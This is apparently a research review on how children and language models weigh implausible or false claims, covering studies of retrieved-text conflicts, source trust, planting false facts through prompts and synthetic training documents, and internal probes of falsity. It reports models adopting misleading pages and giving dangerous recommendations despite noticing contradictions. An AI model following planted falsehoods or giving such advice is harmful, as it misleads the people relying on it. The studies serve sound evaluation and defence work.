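Children may also test a claim when they can, rather than simply believe or reject it. *When children can explain why they believe a claim* (Hermansen, Mathisen and Ronfard, 2024) describes an experiment in which an adult showed children aged four to seven five Russian dolls and asked which was the heaviest. They all chose the biggest. The adult then told some of them that the smallest was the heaviest and left them alone with the dolls. These children were more likely to pick up the biggest and smallest dolls than children whose guess the adult had confirmed. But only the six- and seven-year-olds held both at the same time, which is the direct way to compare their weights.

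Children may say they agree with a false claim but still doubt it, and their actions can reveal that doubt. Neuroscience News' *Children Don't Believe Everything They Are Told* describes a study in which 109 children first said that a rock was hard. An experimenter then told some of them that it was soft. Most of these children agreed, but most also tested the rock when the experimenter left the room. Some children still endorse a false claim after finding evidence against it. In *The Quest for Truth* (2025), 43 percent of the children who had tested a false claim with one kind of experimenter did so, as did 29 percent with another kind. They may have agreed out of politeness, as adults often do. Politeness is less likely to explain the results with stickers, because children who agreed with the adult lost the prize.

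Hermansen and colleagues wanted to know why older children choose better ways to test surprising claims. They told 174 Norwegian children aged 4 to 7 surprising things about objects on a screen, such as that a small rock was much heavier than two larger ones. The children said whether they believed the claim, whether they were sure and how they would check it. Half also had to explain why they felt sure or unsure.

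Older children rejected more of the claims, as the researchers predicted, but they were also more certain, when the researchers had expected them to be less so. Seven-year-olds were most certain when they rejected a claim and least certain when they accepted it, while four-year-olds showed the opposite pattern. Seven-year-olds know that bigger things usually weigh more, so rejection feels safe to them. But a small rock can be heavier than a larger one made of a lighter material, so confident rejection could be dogmatic.

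Asking children to explain themselves did not improve the tests they suggested, perhaps because many of the younger ones had no good reason to give. Those who gave a plausible reason, such as that bigger things are often heavier, were more likely to suggest an efficient test. A child who knows that the doubt is about size and weight also knows what to compare. The evidence linking plausible reasons to efficient tests is provisional. In the first analysis, of only 35 children, the link was no longer significant once the researchers took age into account. It remained significant in larger samples of 65 and 86, which included children who had suggested no test, but the researchers had not planned those analyses in advance.

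The link also remained after the researchers took into account how well each child could pick the best test from three options. They report that 82 percent of the children picked it at least once in three tries, which is not far above the 70 percent expected if every child had guessed.

Young children in some countries do not seem to check surprising claims. Samuel Ronfard and colleagues reported in 2020 that preschoolers in Belarus and Turkey accepted an adult's counterintuitive claim and did not test it when they had the chance. Most families in the Norwegian study, which Ronfard also worked on, were middle-class and well educated. Older children in Belarus and Turkey might behave differently, but researchers cannot assume that every young child will investigate a claim that conflicts with experience.

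Hearing false claims may encourage children to check new ones. Evan Orticio, Martin Meyer and Celeste Kidd tested this in *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims* (2024) with 122 children aged 4 to 7. Some children first heard only true statements about familiar animals, while others heard a mixture of true statements and obvious errors, such as a wrong colour for a zebra's stripes. All the children then heard that every member of an imaginary alien species had three eyes. The aliens on the screen wore dark glasses, and the children could remove as many pairs as they liked before deciding whether the claim was true.

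Children who had heard more false statements looked at more aliens. Those who had heard only true ones checked least, so the researchers suggest that protecting children from all misinformation might make them less careful. Checking more aliens makes a child more likely to find an exception. For example, if four out of 20 aliens lacked the third eye, a child who looked at three would have a 51 percent chance of finding one of them, and a child who looked at eight would have a 90 percent chance.

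In the study by Hoes and colleagues, adults who received warnings about misinformation came to doubt true news as well as false. The children in this experiment responded to errors by gathering more evidence, which can protect them from a false claim without making them reject a true one. But they could recognise the earlier errors because they already knew what a zebra looks like. They would have no such reason to check a source that makes mistakes only about unfamiliar subjects.

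## Do language models trust a retrieved claim less when it is less plausible?

Adults and children give less weight to a claim the further it is from what they already believe. Language models do the same on average, but the size of the effect depends on the model, the instructions and the wording of the claim. Researchers have mostly measured the effect with wrong names, doses and dates, which are very different from the claim in the water text.

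### Early results pointed both ways

The first experiments found that models often kept an answer learned in training even when the passage contradicted it. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with another name of the same kind. They tested T5, a model they had trained to answer questions from passages. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but the model still answered that the country had fought Germany. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, the smallest version of T5 kept the old answer in under 15 percent of the cases where it gave either the old or the new one, while the largest did so in at least 50 percent.

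Two years later, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found nearly the opposite using better-written falsehoods. Replacing a single name in a passage leaves other details that point to the original answer. In one of their examples, London becomes the capital of the USA but still has the Washington Monument. They instead had ChatGPT write a new passage supporting the wrong answer. Given these passages, GPT-4 kept its own answer in only 8.9 percent of the cases in which it chose either that answer or the passage's, and ChatGPT did so in 3.7 percent.

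The new passages were coherent but not always plausible. One described Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France, and cited an official website and a royal palace as evidence. Xie and colleagues also read 50 cases in which a model kept its own answer despite the passage. Most involved common sense that is hard to override, or a passage that didn't directly contradict the model's answer. Because good writing has such a large effect, a fair test of plausibility has to compare equally well-written texts.

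### Adoption falls with distance from the truth

ClashEval, the test in which Wu and colleagues mixed true and false texts, also measured what happens as a false claim gets further from the truth. It has 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, which GPT-4o wrote from real pages. The researchers then altered the answer on each page by set amounts. They multiplied doses, records and figures from the news by ten factors between 0.1 and 10, and moved years by up to a century. For names and cities they used three degrees of strangeness:

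| Original | Slight | Significant | Comical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob Green | Rob Greene | Bilgorn Grevalle | Blob Lawnface |
| Miami | Fort Lauderdale | Marisole | Miameme |

Six models, the newest from 2024, answered the questions first without the page and then with it, under an ordinary instruction to use the retrieved context. The larger the alteration, the less often they adopted the altered claim. GPT-4o's answers about olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, are typical. Without the page, it gave the maximum daily dose for agitation as 20 milligrams, though the correct answer was 30. It accepted the page's figure when that was 30 or 45, but went back to 20 when the page gave 3, 12 or 300.

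The model also adopted the retrieved claim less often when it had more confidence in the answer it gave without the page. Wu and colleagues measured this confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens. For every 10-percentage-point rise in confidence, adoption fell by 1 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the subject. A reasoner who followed Bayes' rule would show both trends.

The models differed greatly in how many false texts they adopted:

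| Model | False texts adopted | True texts adopted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% | 58.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% | 48.0 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% | 37.0 points |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% | 29.5 points |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 79.3% | 26.4 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% | 21.5 points |

The false texts here are those that contradicted a correct answer from the model, and the true texts are those that contradicted a wrong one. ClashEval also reports a much lower rate of adopting false texts for Claude Opus, 15.7 percent. For all six models, this lower figure is half the one in the table, which is the result of dividing by all the conflicts, including an equal number in which the text was right and the model wrong. The higher figure measures how often a false text overrides correct knowledge.

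The differences in the last column probably overstate how well the models judge pages. Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so a model that followed the page whenever its own answer had a low probability would score well without judging the page.

Wu and colleagues used the model's confidence to choose between its answers with and without the retrieved text. They ranked each answer's probability against those of other answers produced in the same way, and kept the answer with the higher rank. With this method, GPT-4o adopted false texts about two thirds less often but wrongly rejected true texts four times as often. Accuracy still rose from 61.5 to 75.4 percent because those wrongful rejections had been rare.

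Adding four related pages to the input made two of the models adopt fewer answers, both false and true. GPT-4o adopted 38 percent of the false answers instead of 58, and nearly as many true ones as before. Claude Opus adopted 24 percent of the false answers instead of 29, but its adoption of true ones fell from 90 to 78 percent.

### Plausible and implausible contradictions

Distance from the truth is only a rough substitute for plausibility. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) compared plausible and implausible contradictions of the same belief. They took questions to which existing sources give two or more answers, showed a model each answer, and asked in several wordings whether it was correct. They kept a question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other, because models often agree with whatever a user proposes. This left 7,250 questions for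 GPT-5.2, the newest model in the study, but only 177 for the much smaller OLMo 2 7B.

Each model then received passages that agreed with its belief or contradicted it. For example, a model might believe that a boulder made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A plausible contradiction would be that Mars's gravity made them, and an implausible one would be that a dance party did.

The plausible contradictions came from the original sources, so somebody had seriously made those claims. GPT-4o wrote the implausible ones, with instructions to make each passage as implausible as possible by going against real-world knowledge or logic, while still trying to trick an average human. In one of the examples it was given, the US Navy starts using a torpedo in 1752, before the United States existed. A language model then rated how likely each passage was to be true, to check that the passage was implausible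 enough.

Sun and colleagues used these passages in five tasks, because following a passage is right in some tasks and wrong in others:

| Task | What the model has to do | Effect of contradicting its belief |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-free | Copy the sentence that answers the question | Little or none |
| Contextual | Answer only from the passage | Lower accuracy |
| Parametric | Ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge | Lower accuracy, especially if the contradiction is plausible |
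| Parametric-contextual | Give both its own answer and the passage's | Lower scores |
| Retrieval-augmented | Read an agreeing and a contradicting passage, and report both answers | Lower scores if the contradiction is plausible than if it is implausible |

The parametric task gives the clearest view of plausibility, because adopting the contradiction is always a mistake there. Accuracy means choosing the answer that the model had accepted earlier, whether or not it is true, and guessing among the four options would give 25 percent:

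| Model | Agreeing passage | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89.2% | 33.7% | 71.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.8% | 48.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.7% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.6% | 18.4% | 51.4% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 57.5% | 31.6% | 50.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 55.7% | 11.9% | 31.2% |

Every model kept to its belief more often when the contradiction was implausible. The difference was largest for GPT-5.2, whose score fell 55.5 points with plausible contradictions and 17.4 with implausible ones. Even the smaller drop is a serious failure, because GPT-5.2 was instructed to ignore the passage.

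A further check in *Task Matters* appears to support this result, although its reported scores point the other way. The check covers only questions that a model always answered correctly with an agreeing passage, and Mistral 7B scores 63.5 percent with plausible contradictions and 45.3 percent with implausible ones. These figures are almost certainly running averages, because three rows of the same table read 100, 50, 33.3 and 25, which is what a score of 100 followed by three zeros would produce. Undoing the averaging gives Mistral about 27 percent with plausible contradictions and 50 percent with implausible ones.

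Plausibility had no such consistent effect when the models had to answer only from the passage. Qwen2.5 14B gave the passage's answer 70.2 percent of the time when it was plausible and 41.6 percent when it was not. But Mistral 7B followed implausible passages more often than plausible ones, 38.2 percent of the time compared with 28.5 percent. GPT-5.2 was about 31 percentage points less accurate with implausible contradictions than with agreeing passages, so it sometimes rejected an implausible passage despite being told to answer only from it.

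Explanations made plausible contradictions even more persuasive. Sun and colleagues had a language model explain why the contradicting answer was right. Adding this explanation lowered Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy from 25.7 to 4.1 percent on the parametric task, where models were supposed to ignore the passage. Repeating the original passage to the same length also made models follow it more when they were supposed to, but distracted them less on the parametric task.

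Conflicts also affect models that grade other models' work. In one case, GPT-4o graded an answer against a key that said only "Yes", meaning that people can treat toothache at home. The answer agreed with the key but also repeated a passage's advice to use sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous, although its task was only to compare the answer with the key. On a sample of 50 answers, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less than they agreed with each other (0.79 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

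### The same claim in different words

A claim's wording also affects whether models accept it. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, put each of 3,462 false claims into 19 wordings, which keeps the plausibility of the claim itself constant. They analysed 16 models with up to 30 billion parameters, using only facts that a model got right when nobody contradicted them. A model counted as following the claim that London is the capital of France only if it answered "yes" when asked about London and "no" when asked about Paris.

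Models followed a claim more often than average if it sounded formal, cited an authority, or was phrased as a command to remember it. They followed it less often if it was phrased as a question, contained a word such as "might", or was reported as the belief of somebody's brother. Some of this is reasonable, since a reference work is usually more reliable than a relative's opinion. But one of the most persuasive wordings addressed the model like a small child, which doesn't make a claim any more likely to be true.

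The results measure obedience as well as belief. The sentence "Suppose London is the capital of France" was also more persuasive than average, but a model that then answers "yes" may only be accepting the premise for the sake of argument, as a person might. In the Llama and Gemma families, larger models followed the false claims less. Because every claim was false, this could mean either that larger models are better at telling true claims from false ones or that they are more resistant to any claim that contradicts what they learned in training.

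### Real pages that disagree about health

Most of these experiments used passages that researchers or language models had altered or written. Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025), in *HealthContradict*, used real web pages instead. They collected 920 pairs of pages that give opposite answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether coffee can help people lose weight. Scientific evidence supports one page in each pair. These are four of the eight models that they tested:

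| Accuracy with | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 mini | Meditron3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No page | 77.5% | 80.2% | 82.4% | 77.9% |
| The correct page | 97.5% | 95.5% | 91.1% | 70.0% |
| The incorrect page | 64.5% | 42.3% | 60.8% | 37.8% |
| Both, correct page first | 94.5% | 83.3% | 79.6% | 59.6% |
| Both, incorrect page first | 81.1% | 78.8% | 79.8% | 54.4% |

The right answer was "no" in 73.5 percent of cases, so a model that always answered "no" would have matched or beaten several of these scores. Still, the incorrect pages clearly misled all four models. The false claims are ordinary ones that many people believe, so a plausibility check gives little protection against them.

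Meditron3 8B is a version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra medical training. Without a page, it was only 4.5 points more accurate than Llama, but it handled pages much better. When the models had answered correctly without a page, an incorrect page changed 58.7 percent of Llama's answers and 31.9 percent of Meditron's. When they had answered incorrectly, a correct page corrected only 33.5 percent of Llama's answers and 61.7 percent of Meditron's. Llama was therefore more likely to change its answer to match a false page than a true one. A general tendency to answer "yes" when given a page would explain this, since most of the false pages supported "yes" and most of the true ones supported "no".

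The models had instructions to answer only from the page, so a model that gave the right answer after reading an incorrect page had either misread the page or disobeyed. Zhang and colleagues count this as resistance to misinformation, but it would be an error in the contextual task of *Task Matters*.

Newer models also have trouble with plausible misinformation when several documents disagree. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* includes a test in which some of the false evidence is written in the style of research abstracts. GPT-5 answered correctly in 61.5 percent of these cases, Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 54.6 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 38.6 percent.

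### Do the results extend to physical impossibility?

Even if models adopt a tenfold dose less often than a slightly wrong one, most of this evidence doesn't show that they would adopt a physically impossible claim least often of all. Most of the claims tested are implausible but physically possible. A man could be called Blob Lawnface, and a patient could swallow ten times the right dose. A navy with torpedoes in 1752 contradicts history rather than a law of nature. GPT-4o could contradict any kind of real-world knowledge in the implausible passages, so a few of them may describe physically impossible events, but *Task Matters* does not score those separately.

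Longpre and colleagues tested even stranger claims by replacing answers with things of the wrong kind. In one passage, the United Nations guards the gates of heaven. When they replaced a number or date with a name, T5 kept its original answer at least 83 percent of the time on questions close to its training. But the model may have been reacting to broken sentences, since human graders found only 16 percent of these passages fluent, compared with 84 percent of those with an ordinary change of name.

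The plausible and implausible passages in *Task Matters* also differ in how they were written. The plausible ones came from existing sources, while GPT-4o wrote the implausible ones and was told to remove any explanation. The same study found that models are much more likely to adopt a contradiction when it comes with an explanation, so the missing explanations could account for some of the gap between 33.7 and 71.8 percent. In ClashEval, most of the page was left unchanged, so a dose raised tenfold might clash with other doses on the same page, much as London clashed with the Washington Monument.

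ClashEval's sports records come closest to physical impossibility. A tenth of the men's Olympic 100-metre record of 9.63 seconds is 0.963 seconds. Running that fast from a standing start would require a steady acceleration of about 22 times that of gravity, which no human could produce. But Wu and colleagues fitted a straight line through all the alterations, and a straight line cannot show whether adoption drops suddenly when a time becomes impossible.

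In one discouraging example, they give 49.45 seconds as the correct Olympic record for 10,000 metres of speed skating, which is an average of 728 kilometres per hour. The real record is over twelve minutes, so the researchers probably lost the minutes when they extracted the data. GPT-4o rejected a page that gave the record as 4.904 seconds but accepted one that gave 19.618 seconds, which would mean skating faster than sound.

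How far a claim is from the truth also doesn't reliably show whether it is impossible. In kelvins, 100 degrees Celsius is only 1.37 times the freezing point of water, so the water text makes a smaller change than the page GPT-4o accepted, which raised the olanzapine dose by half. In the earlier kettle example, the impossible time of one minute is 0.36 times the true time of nearly three, which would be a moderate alteration in ClashEval.

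### The missing experiment

The test FaithEval does include passages that contradict basic science, but it rewards models for following them. To find out whether models resist impossible claims as such, researchers would have to vary possibility and plausibility separately. The kettle makes this easy, because bringing its litre of water to the boil always takes about 335,000 joules:

| | Sounds ordinary | Sounds odd |
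|---|---|---|
| **Possible** | A 2-kilowatt kettle takes 3 minutes (360,000 joules) | A 6-kilowatt kettle takes 1 minute (360,000 joules) |
| **Impossible** | A 2-kilowatt kettle takes 1 minute (120,000 joules) | A 6-kilowatt kettle takes 20 seconds (120,000 joules) |

A 6-kilowatt kettle is odd because an ordinary household socket can't supply that much power, but a commercial machine with its own supply could work. Each claim would appear on the same product page with only the numbers changed, and the model would have to tell a customer how long the kettle takes to boil. The model would be adopting the claim if it repeated the page's time without objecting.

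Suppose that a model adopts 95 percent of the ordinary possible claims, 70 percent of the odd possible ones, 85 percent of the ordinary impossible ones and 40 percent of the odd impossible ones. Averaging over the two levels of oddness gives the effect of impossibility, and averaging over the two levels of possibility gives the effect of oddness:

effect of impossibility = (95 + 70) / 2 − (85 + 40) / 2 = 20 points

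effect of oddness = (95 + 85) / 2 − (70 + 40) / 2 = 35 points

This imaginary model would respond both to how odd a claim sounds and to whether it can be true, but more to how odd it sounds. A model that responded only to oddness would adopt the impossible one-minute claim about the 2-kilowatt kettle more often than the true claim about the 6-kilowatt one, so it would both accept false claims and reject true ones.

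The researchers would need a few hundred of these sets of four, on subjects ranging from heat to chemistry. With 200 sets, a difference between 60 and 45 percent adoption would be about three times its standard error. The possible claims should describe real products, so that rejecting them counts as dogmatism. The same person should write all four pages in a set, and people who don't know the purpose of the study should rate each page for fluency and oddness. The researchers could then drop any set in which the impossible pages are rated less fluent or odder than the possible ones.

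They should also ask the model about each kettle without a page, and keep only the sets that it judges correctly every time. Otherwise the model might often adopt a page's claim only because it doesn't know enough physics. Half of the customers' questions should require a calculation, such as the cost of the electricity used, and half should not. This would show whether models still notice a violation when, unlike in Yang and Wang's tests, they have no other reason to calculate.

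## Why do models repeat claims that they can recognise as false?

A model that tells a customer that a 2-kilowatt kettle boils a litre of water in one minute may not know enough physics to reject the claim, or it may know enough and repeat the claim anyway. In the second case, training the model on more physics would not help.

To show that a model repeated a claim it could recognise as false, researchers need separate evidence that it could recognise the error. For example, the model might give the right verdict when asked directly, or mention the problem in the same reply that repeats the claim. Its internal activity might also differ between true and false statements. In late 2026, Yang and Wang found clear cases in which recent models pointed out that a mechanics problem was impossible and then reported it as "solved".

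### Knowing which source is better

*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) examined whether models act on what they know about sources. GPT-4o wrote documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters. Some imitated the Encyclopaedia Britannica or the New York Times, and others fan fiction or 4chan, an anonymous forum known for provocation and satire. In one example, an encyclopedia entry gives an institute's annual budget as $11 billion, while a character in a story remembers reading that it was $9.5 billion. The models had no background knowledge of these invented subjects, so they could judge the claims only by their source.

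Each document came with a web address, and the instructions told the models to evaluate the sources and discard the less trustworthy ones. These are the error rates when the bad source was 4chan and the good one, if there was one, was Britannica:

| Model | Answered from the 4chan post when nothing else was relevant | Did not give Britannica's answer when the two disagreed | Used the 4chan post's information in a summary |
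|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 18.3% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 10.3% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 2.7% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 95.8% | 1.3% | 23.7% |
| o3 | 99.2% | 1.3% | 40.7% |

OpenAI's o3 almost always gave Britannica's answer when Britannica and the forum disagreed, so it could evidently tell them apart. It still repeated the forum's figure nearly every time it had no better source, and it used the forum's information in two fifths of its summaries. Ahdritz and Kleiman report that every model could identify the better sources when asked separately, but they give no figures.

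Gemini's written reasoning shows how such a mistake can develop. In one case it wrote that fan fiction is not a factual source and that it would use the story only with caution, perhaps if another document confirmed it. No other document did, but Gemini's draft still mentioned grants like those in the story, and its final summary named the story's "Climate Resilience Grant Program".

The first column of the table probably makes the models look worse than they are. An instruction to discard "less trustworthy" sources is ambiguous when only one source addresses the question. The models also had to write either a bare answer or "I don't know", so they could not give the figure and warn that it came from an anonymous forum. The summaries are harder to excuse, because a model could have left out the forum's claims.

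### Noticing a contradiction and giving bad advice

In *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) call this problem the monitoring-control gap. The name comes from a distinction in psychology between noticing that something is wrong and changing one's behaviour as a result.

They tested it with six scripted conversations about health, technical safety, finance and the environment. At each of four turns, the system retrieved five documents and kept them in the model's input for the rest of the conversation. Some of the documents were misleading. The third question asked the model to reconcile the conflicting evidence, and the fourth asked what to do. A program counted the contradiction as acknowledged if the third reply contained a word such as "however", and a small language model judged whether the final recommendation was dangerous:

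| Model | Acknowledged the contradiction | Made a dangerous recommendation, according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 44% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51% | 67% |
| Mistral 7B | 12% | 18% |
| Llama 3 8B | 24% | 39% |

Yu and colleagues also compared the conversations in which each model had acknowledged the contradiction with those in which it had not. The rates of dangerous recommendations differed by less than 10 percentage points in all four cases.

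However, the judge agreed poorly with human raters. On a scale from chance (0) to perfect agreement (1), it scored only 0.12 with them, while two human raters scored 0.66 with each other. It labelled 41 percent of a sample of replies dangerous, while people labelled only 15 percent that way. It often mistook a safe discussion of a risk for a recommendation to take it. It also ranked the models differently from people, so the differences between the rows of the table mean little. A larger judge scored higher, but only 0.38.

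The main result held up when people labelled 450 pairs of replies. By their labels, acknowledging the contradiction changed the rate of dangerous recommendations by at most 2.2 percentage points in any of the four models. But they found few dangerous recommendations, so this sample could easily have missed a real effect of several percentage points.

The evidence that the gap grows with model size is weaker. Among replies that acknowledged a contradiction, people judged 33.3 percent dangerous for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 90.9 percent for the largest, which has 32 billion parameters. The samples are small, and 90.9 percent could be as few as 10 replies out of 11. The figure for the 7B model was 53.8 percent, but people judged only 15 percent of its replies dangerous elsewhere in the study, so this sample probably contained unusually many bad replies. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, made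 dangerous recommendations at most 0.5 percent of the time with an ordinary prompt, even according to the unreliable judge.

### Following a retrieved misconception

Suppose a retrieved page repeats the common misconception that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A model that is asked whether this is true and answers "yes" may have known the claim was false but followed the page, or it may have already believed the claim. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain why a final answer doesn't reveal whether it came from the page or from the model's own belief.

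Chen and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. When the only retrieved text was the most common misconception, the model got 15.0 percent right. They did not ask the same questions without the text, so the text may not have caused all the mistakes.

In a second version of the prompt, the model had to state the text's answer and its own, compare them, find the claim responsible for any conflict, and then decide. Accuracy rose to 62.0 percent with the same misleading texts. This partly explains why models repeat false claims, since it shows that the model could correctly answer many questions that it otherwise got wrong.

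Some of this improvement probably came from general suspicion of the text, because rejecting it was right on every question. On another set of questions, the same prompt made Gemini favour its own beliefs over the text more often, which raised its accuracy with altered texts from 63.0 to 78.1 percent but lowered its accuracy with the original texts from 84.9 to 67.2 percent.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the written comparison determined the answer. They inserted "I will trust the context completely, no conflict exists" into the model's reasoning. Gemini's accuracy with altered texts fell from 78.1 to 28.0 percent. However, the inserted sentence contains an instruction as well as a false claim, so Gemini may have just obeyed the instruction. The accuracy of three Claude models changed by no more than about 7 percent of its original value. Their written comparisons may have little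 influence on their answers. If so, reading their reasoning would not reveal why they followed or rejected a text.

### Signs of falsity inside the model

Researchers can also look for recognition in the numbers that a model computes as it reads. They usually use a linear probe, which scores each statement much like the directions that separate impossible from improbable events, but is trained instead of being computed by averaging differences between pairs. Using statements that they know to be true or false, researchers adjust the weight on each number until true statements tend to score high and false ones low. They then test the probe on new statements. If it works, these numbers contain information that distinguishes true from false statements, though the model may not use that information.

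Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used a different method, which translates activity in a middle layer into words the model is inclined to produce. They put a fact in the instructions at the start of Qwen3-8B's input. When the model finished reading the fact, they counted how many of the ten strongest words were terms such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. The average was 0.534 for false facts and 0.007 for true ones.

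The unmodified model therefore registered something about falsity before it began to answer. However, the statement was in the model's instructions, and a model might process a long web page differently. The word count also does not show whether the signal affects the answer.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, investigated how deeply models can come to believe false facts. They divided the facts into four grades according to how much they conflict with what a model already knows:

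| Grade | Example | Conflict with background knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | The training data say nothing about it |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts reports of a particular event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Sounds plausible but is technically wrong |
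| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science or history |

The last example is physically impossible because gravity follows an inverse square law. Doubling the distance between two bodies reduces the force to a quarter. Under an inverse cube law, the force would fall to an eighth.

One way to implant a fact was to state it in the model's instructions. For each fact, a language model wrote 20 versions meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the best. Llama 3.3 70B then often used the fact in practical tasks. For example, if its instructions said that cakes bake at 450 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 350, it might use the higher temperature in a recipe or oven software. It used the egregious facts less.

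The model often abandoned these beliefs when the researchers told it to rely on common sense and first principles, or when another model argued against them for four turns. When the researchers asked it to use common sense, they also gave it a strong hint by saying that someone had taught it something false. The hint cannot fully explain why the model abandoned the beliefs, because models that had acquired the same beliefs through training mostly kept them when they got the same hint.

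The evidence from inside the model is mixed. A standard probe, trained on ordinary true and false statements, classified most of the prompted falsehoods as true, though not the most egregious, and classified the facts they replaced as false. Slocum and colleagues then built a stricter probe in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, trained on both implanted and ordinary true and false facts, which could tell the prompted falsehoods from true statements. They caution that this need not mean the model disbelieves the falsehoods, because a probe can pick up other features, such as words expressing surprise.

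The standard probe's results seem to conflict with the word counts from Qwen, which rose when the model read a false fact. But the two experiments used different models and methods, and a single sentence is less persuasive than a prompt chosen to be convincing. A convincing retrieved text might change the model's answer and also weaken the internal sign that the claim is false. If so, a monitor that relied on that sign would fail most often on the texts that mislead models most.

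### Reading a falsehood and training on one

Training a model on a text, unlike retrieving the text, changes the model's parameters. Slocum and colleagues also trained models on 40,000 invented documents per false claim, including articles and textbook passages that treated the claim as true. These models usually defended the claim when challenged, and even the stricter probe could not distinguish some of the most plausible falsehoods from true statements.

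Training instilled egregious falsehoods less firmly, and whether a model treated one as true could depend on the task. A model trained on thousands of documents that taught the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it.

The researchers also put a warning at the top of every training document, saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The warnings weakened belief in the egregious falsehoods but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones. Yet the models easily recognised that the documents were false when asked whether to trust them. Changing how credible the people and institutions in the documents looked also made little difference to belief.

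A model that reads a retrieved page to answer a question can still use a warning on it to decide what to say. The experiment shows only that a model can recognise a warning and still absorb the claim beneath it during training. This kind of training teaches the model to predict the words of a document whether or not the document is true, so it must learn the false claim to predict well.

### Four explanations

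One explanation is that attention heads, which let a model draw on earlier parts of its input as it processes each token, promote competing answers. In 2024 Zhuoran Jin and colleagues reported that some heads in the later layers mainly promote the answer a model learned in training, while others promote the answer in the supplied text. Switching off heads of one type made models rely more on the other source. In 2025 Gaotang Li, Yuzhong Chen and Hanghang Tong found that many influential heads do both, so heads do not divide cleanly into two types.

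Switching off attention heads can show what causes a model's answer, which probes cannot do. These experiments explain how the text's answer can override the model's own knowledge, but not why the model doesn't flag that answer as false. A head that promotes "0 degrees" as the freezing point of water does not necessarily mark "100 degrees" as false.

Yu and colleagues argue that models notice the contradiction but fail when they choose an action. Qwen2.5 7B attended two to four times as much to words such as "however" and "conflicting" when it gave a dangerous recommendation as when it gave a safe one. But their judge often labelled safe discussions of risk as dangerous, and a model that is discussing a conflict would naturally attend to those words. Yu and colleagues also trained a probe to predict dangerous recommendations from the model's activity one turn earlier. It was right 64.5 percent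 of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. It worked best at the earliest layer they examined, where the activity mostly reflects the words in the input, so it may have learned little about what the model understood. They acknowledge that none of this evidence is causal.

Training may also reward agreement with the text. During pretraining, a model can often predict the next word by repeating a name or number from earlier in the document. Developers may then train it to answer questions from passages, and if those passages are nearly always true, objecting to one rarely earns a reward. Ahdritz and Kleiman add that pretraining mixes documents of varying quality, usually without saying where each came from, so a model gets little practice at treating sources differently.

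This explanation depends on how the model was trained. Longpre and colleagues trained T5 to answer from passages, but the larger versions often ignored an altered passage. The training passages were accurate, so a model that memorised the answers could do well without reading closely. Training on passages can therefore make a model rely on them too much or too little, depending on which shortcut it learns.

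A model may also accept the text for the sake of the task, as a student accepts the premises of an exam question. This explanation fits the collapse of the prompted beliefs well. Slocum and colleagues found a similar pattern when they told a model to pretend that a false fact was true. The model went along with the fact when answering ordinary questions but did poorly when told to scrutinise its reasoning.

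But stipulation cannot explain every case. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.2 usually gave up its earlier belief when a passage plausibly contradicted it, despite instructions to ignore the passage. *The SMeL Test* likewise instructed models to discard bad sources. A model that followed a text in these tests had misunderstood the task or could not keep the text from influencing its answer.

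The fourth explanation is that a misleading text makes the model more confident. In 2025 Heydar Soudani, Evangelos Kanoulas and Faegheh Hasibi reported that common measures of a model's uncertainty tend to fall when someone adds a document to its input, even if the document is irrelevant. Many of these measures depend on the probabilities the model gives to the words in its answer, and those probabilities are high when it can copy the answer from the input. A model could be unsure of a drug dose before reading a page and appear almost certain afterwards, even if the page is wrong.

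A model's high confidence may result from copying a text rather than cause the copying. The confidence does harm when something else relies on it, such as a program that searches again or warns the user only if the model seems unsure. Such a program would do neither in the cases where a false text had been most persuasive.

### Experiments that could separate them

The explanations can be true together. Training might produce the heads that copy from a text, for instance, and copying might then raise the model's confidence. Experiments could still show how much each contributes, by changing one thing at a time while the model reads the water text:

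| Explanation | Change | Result that would support it |
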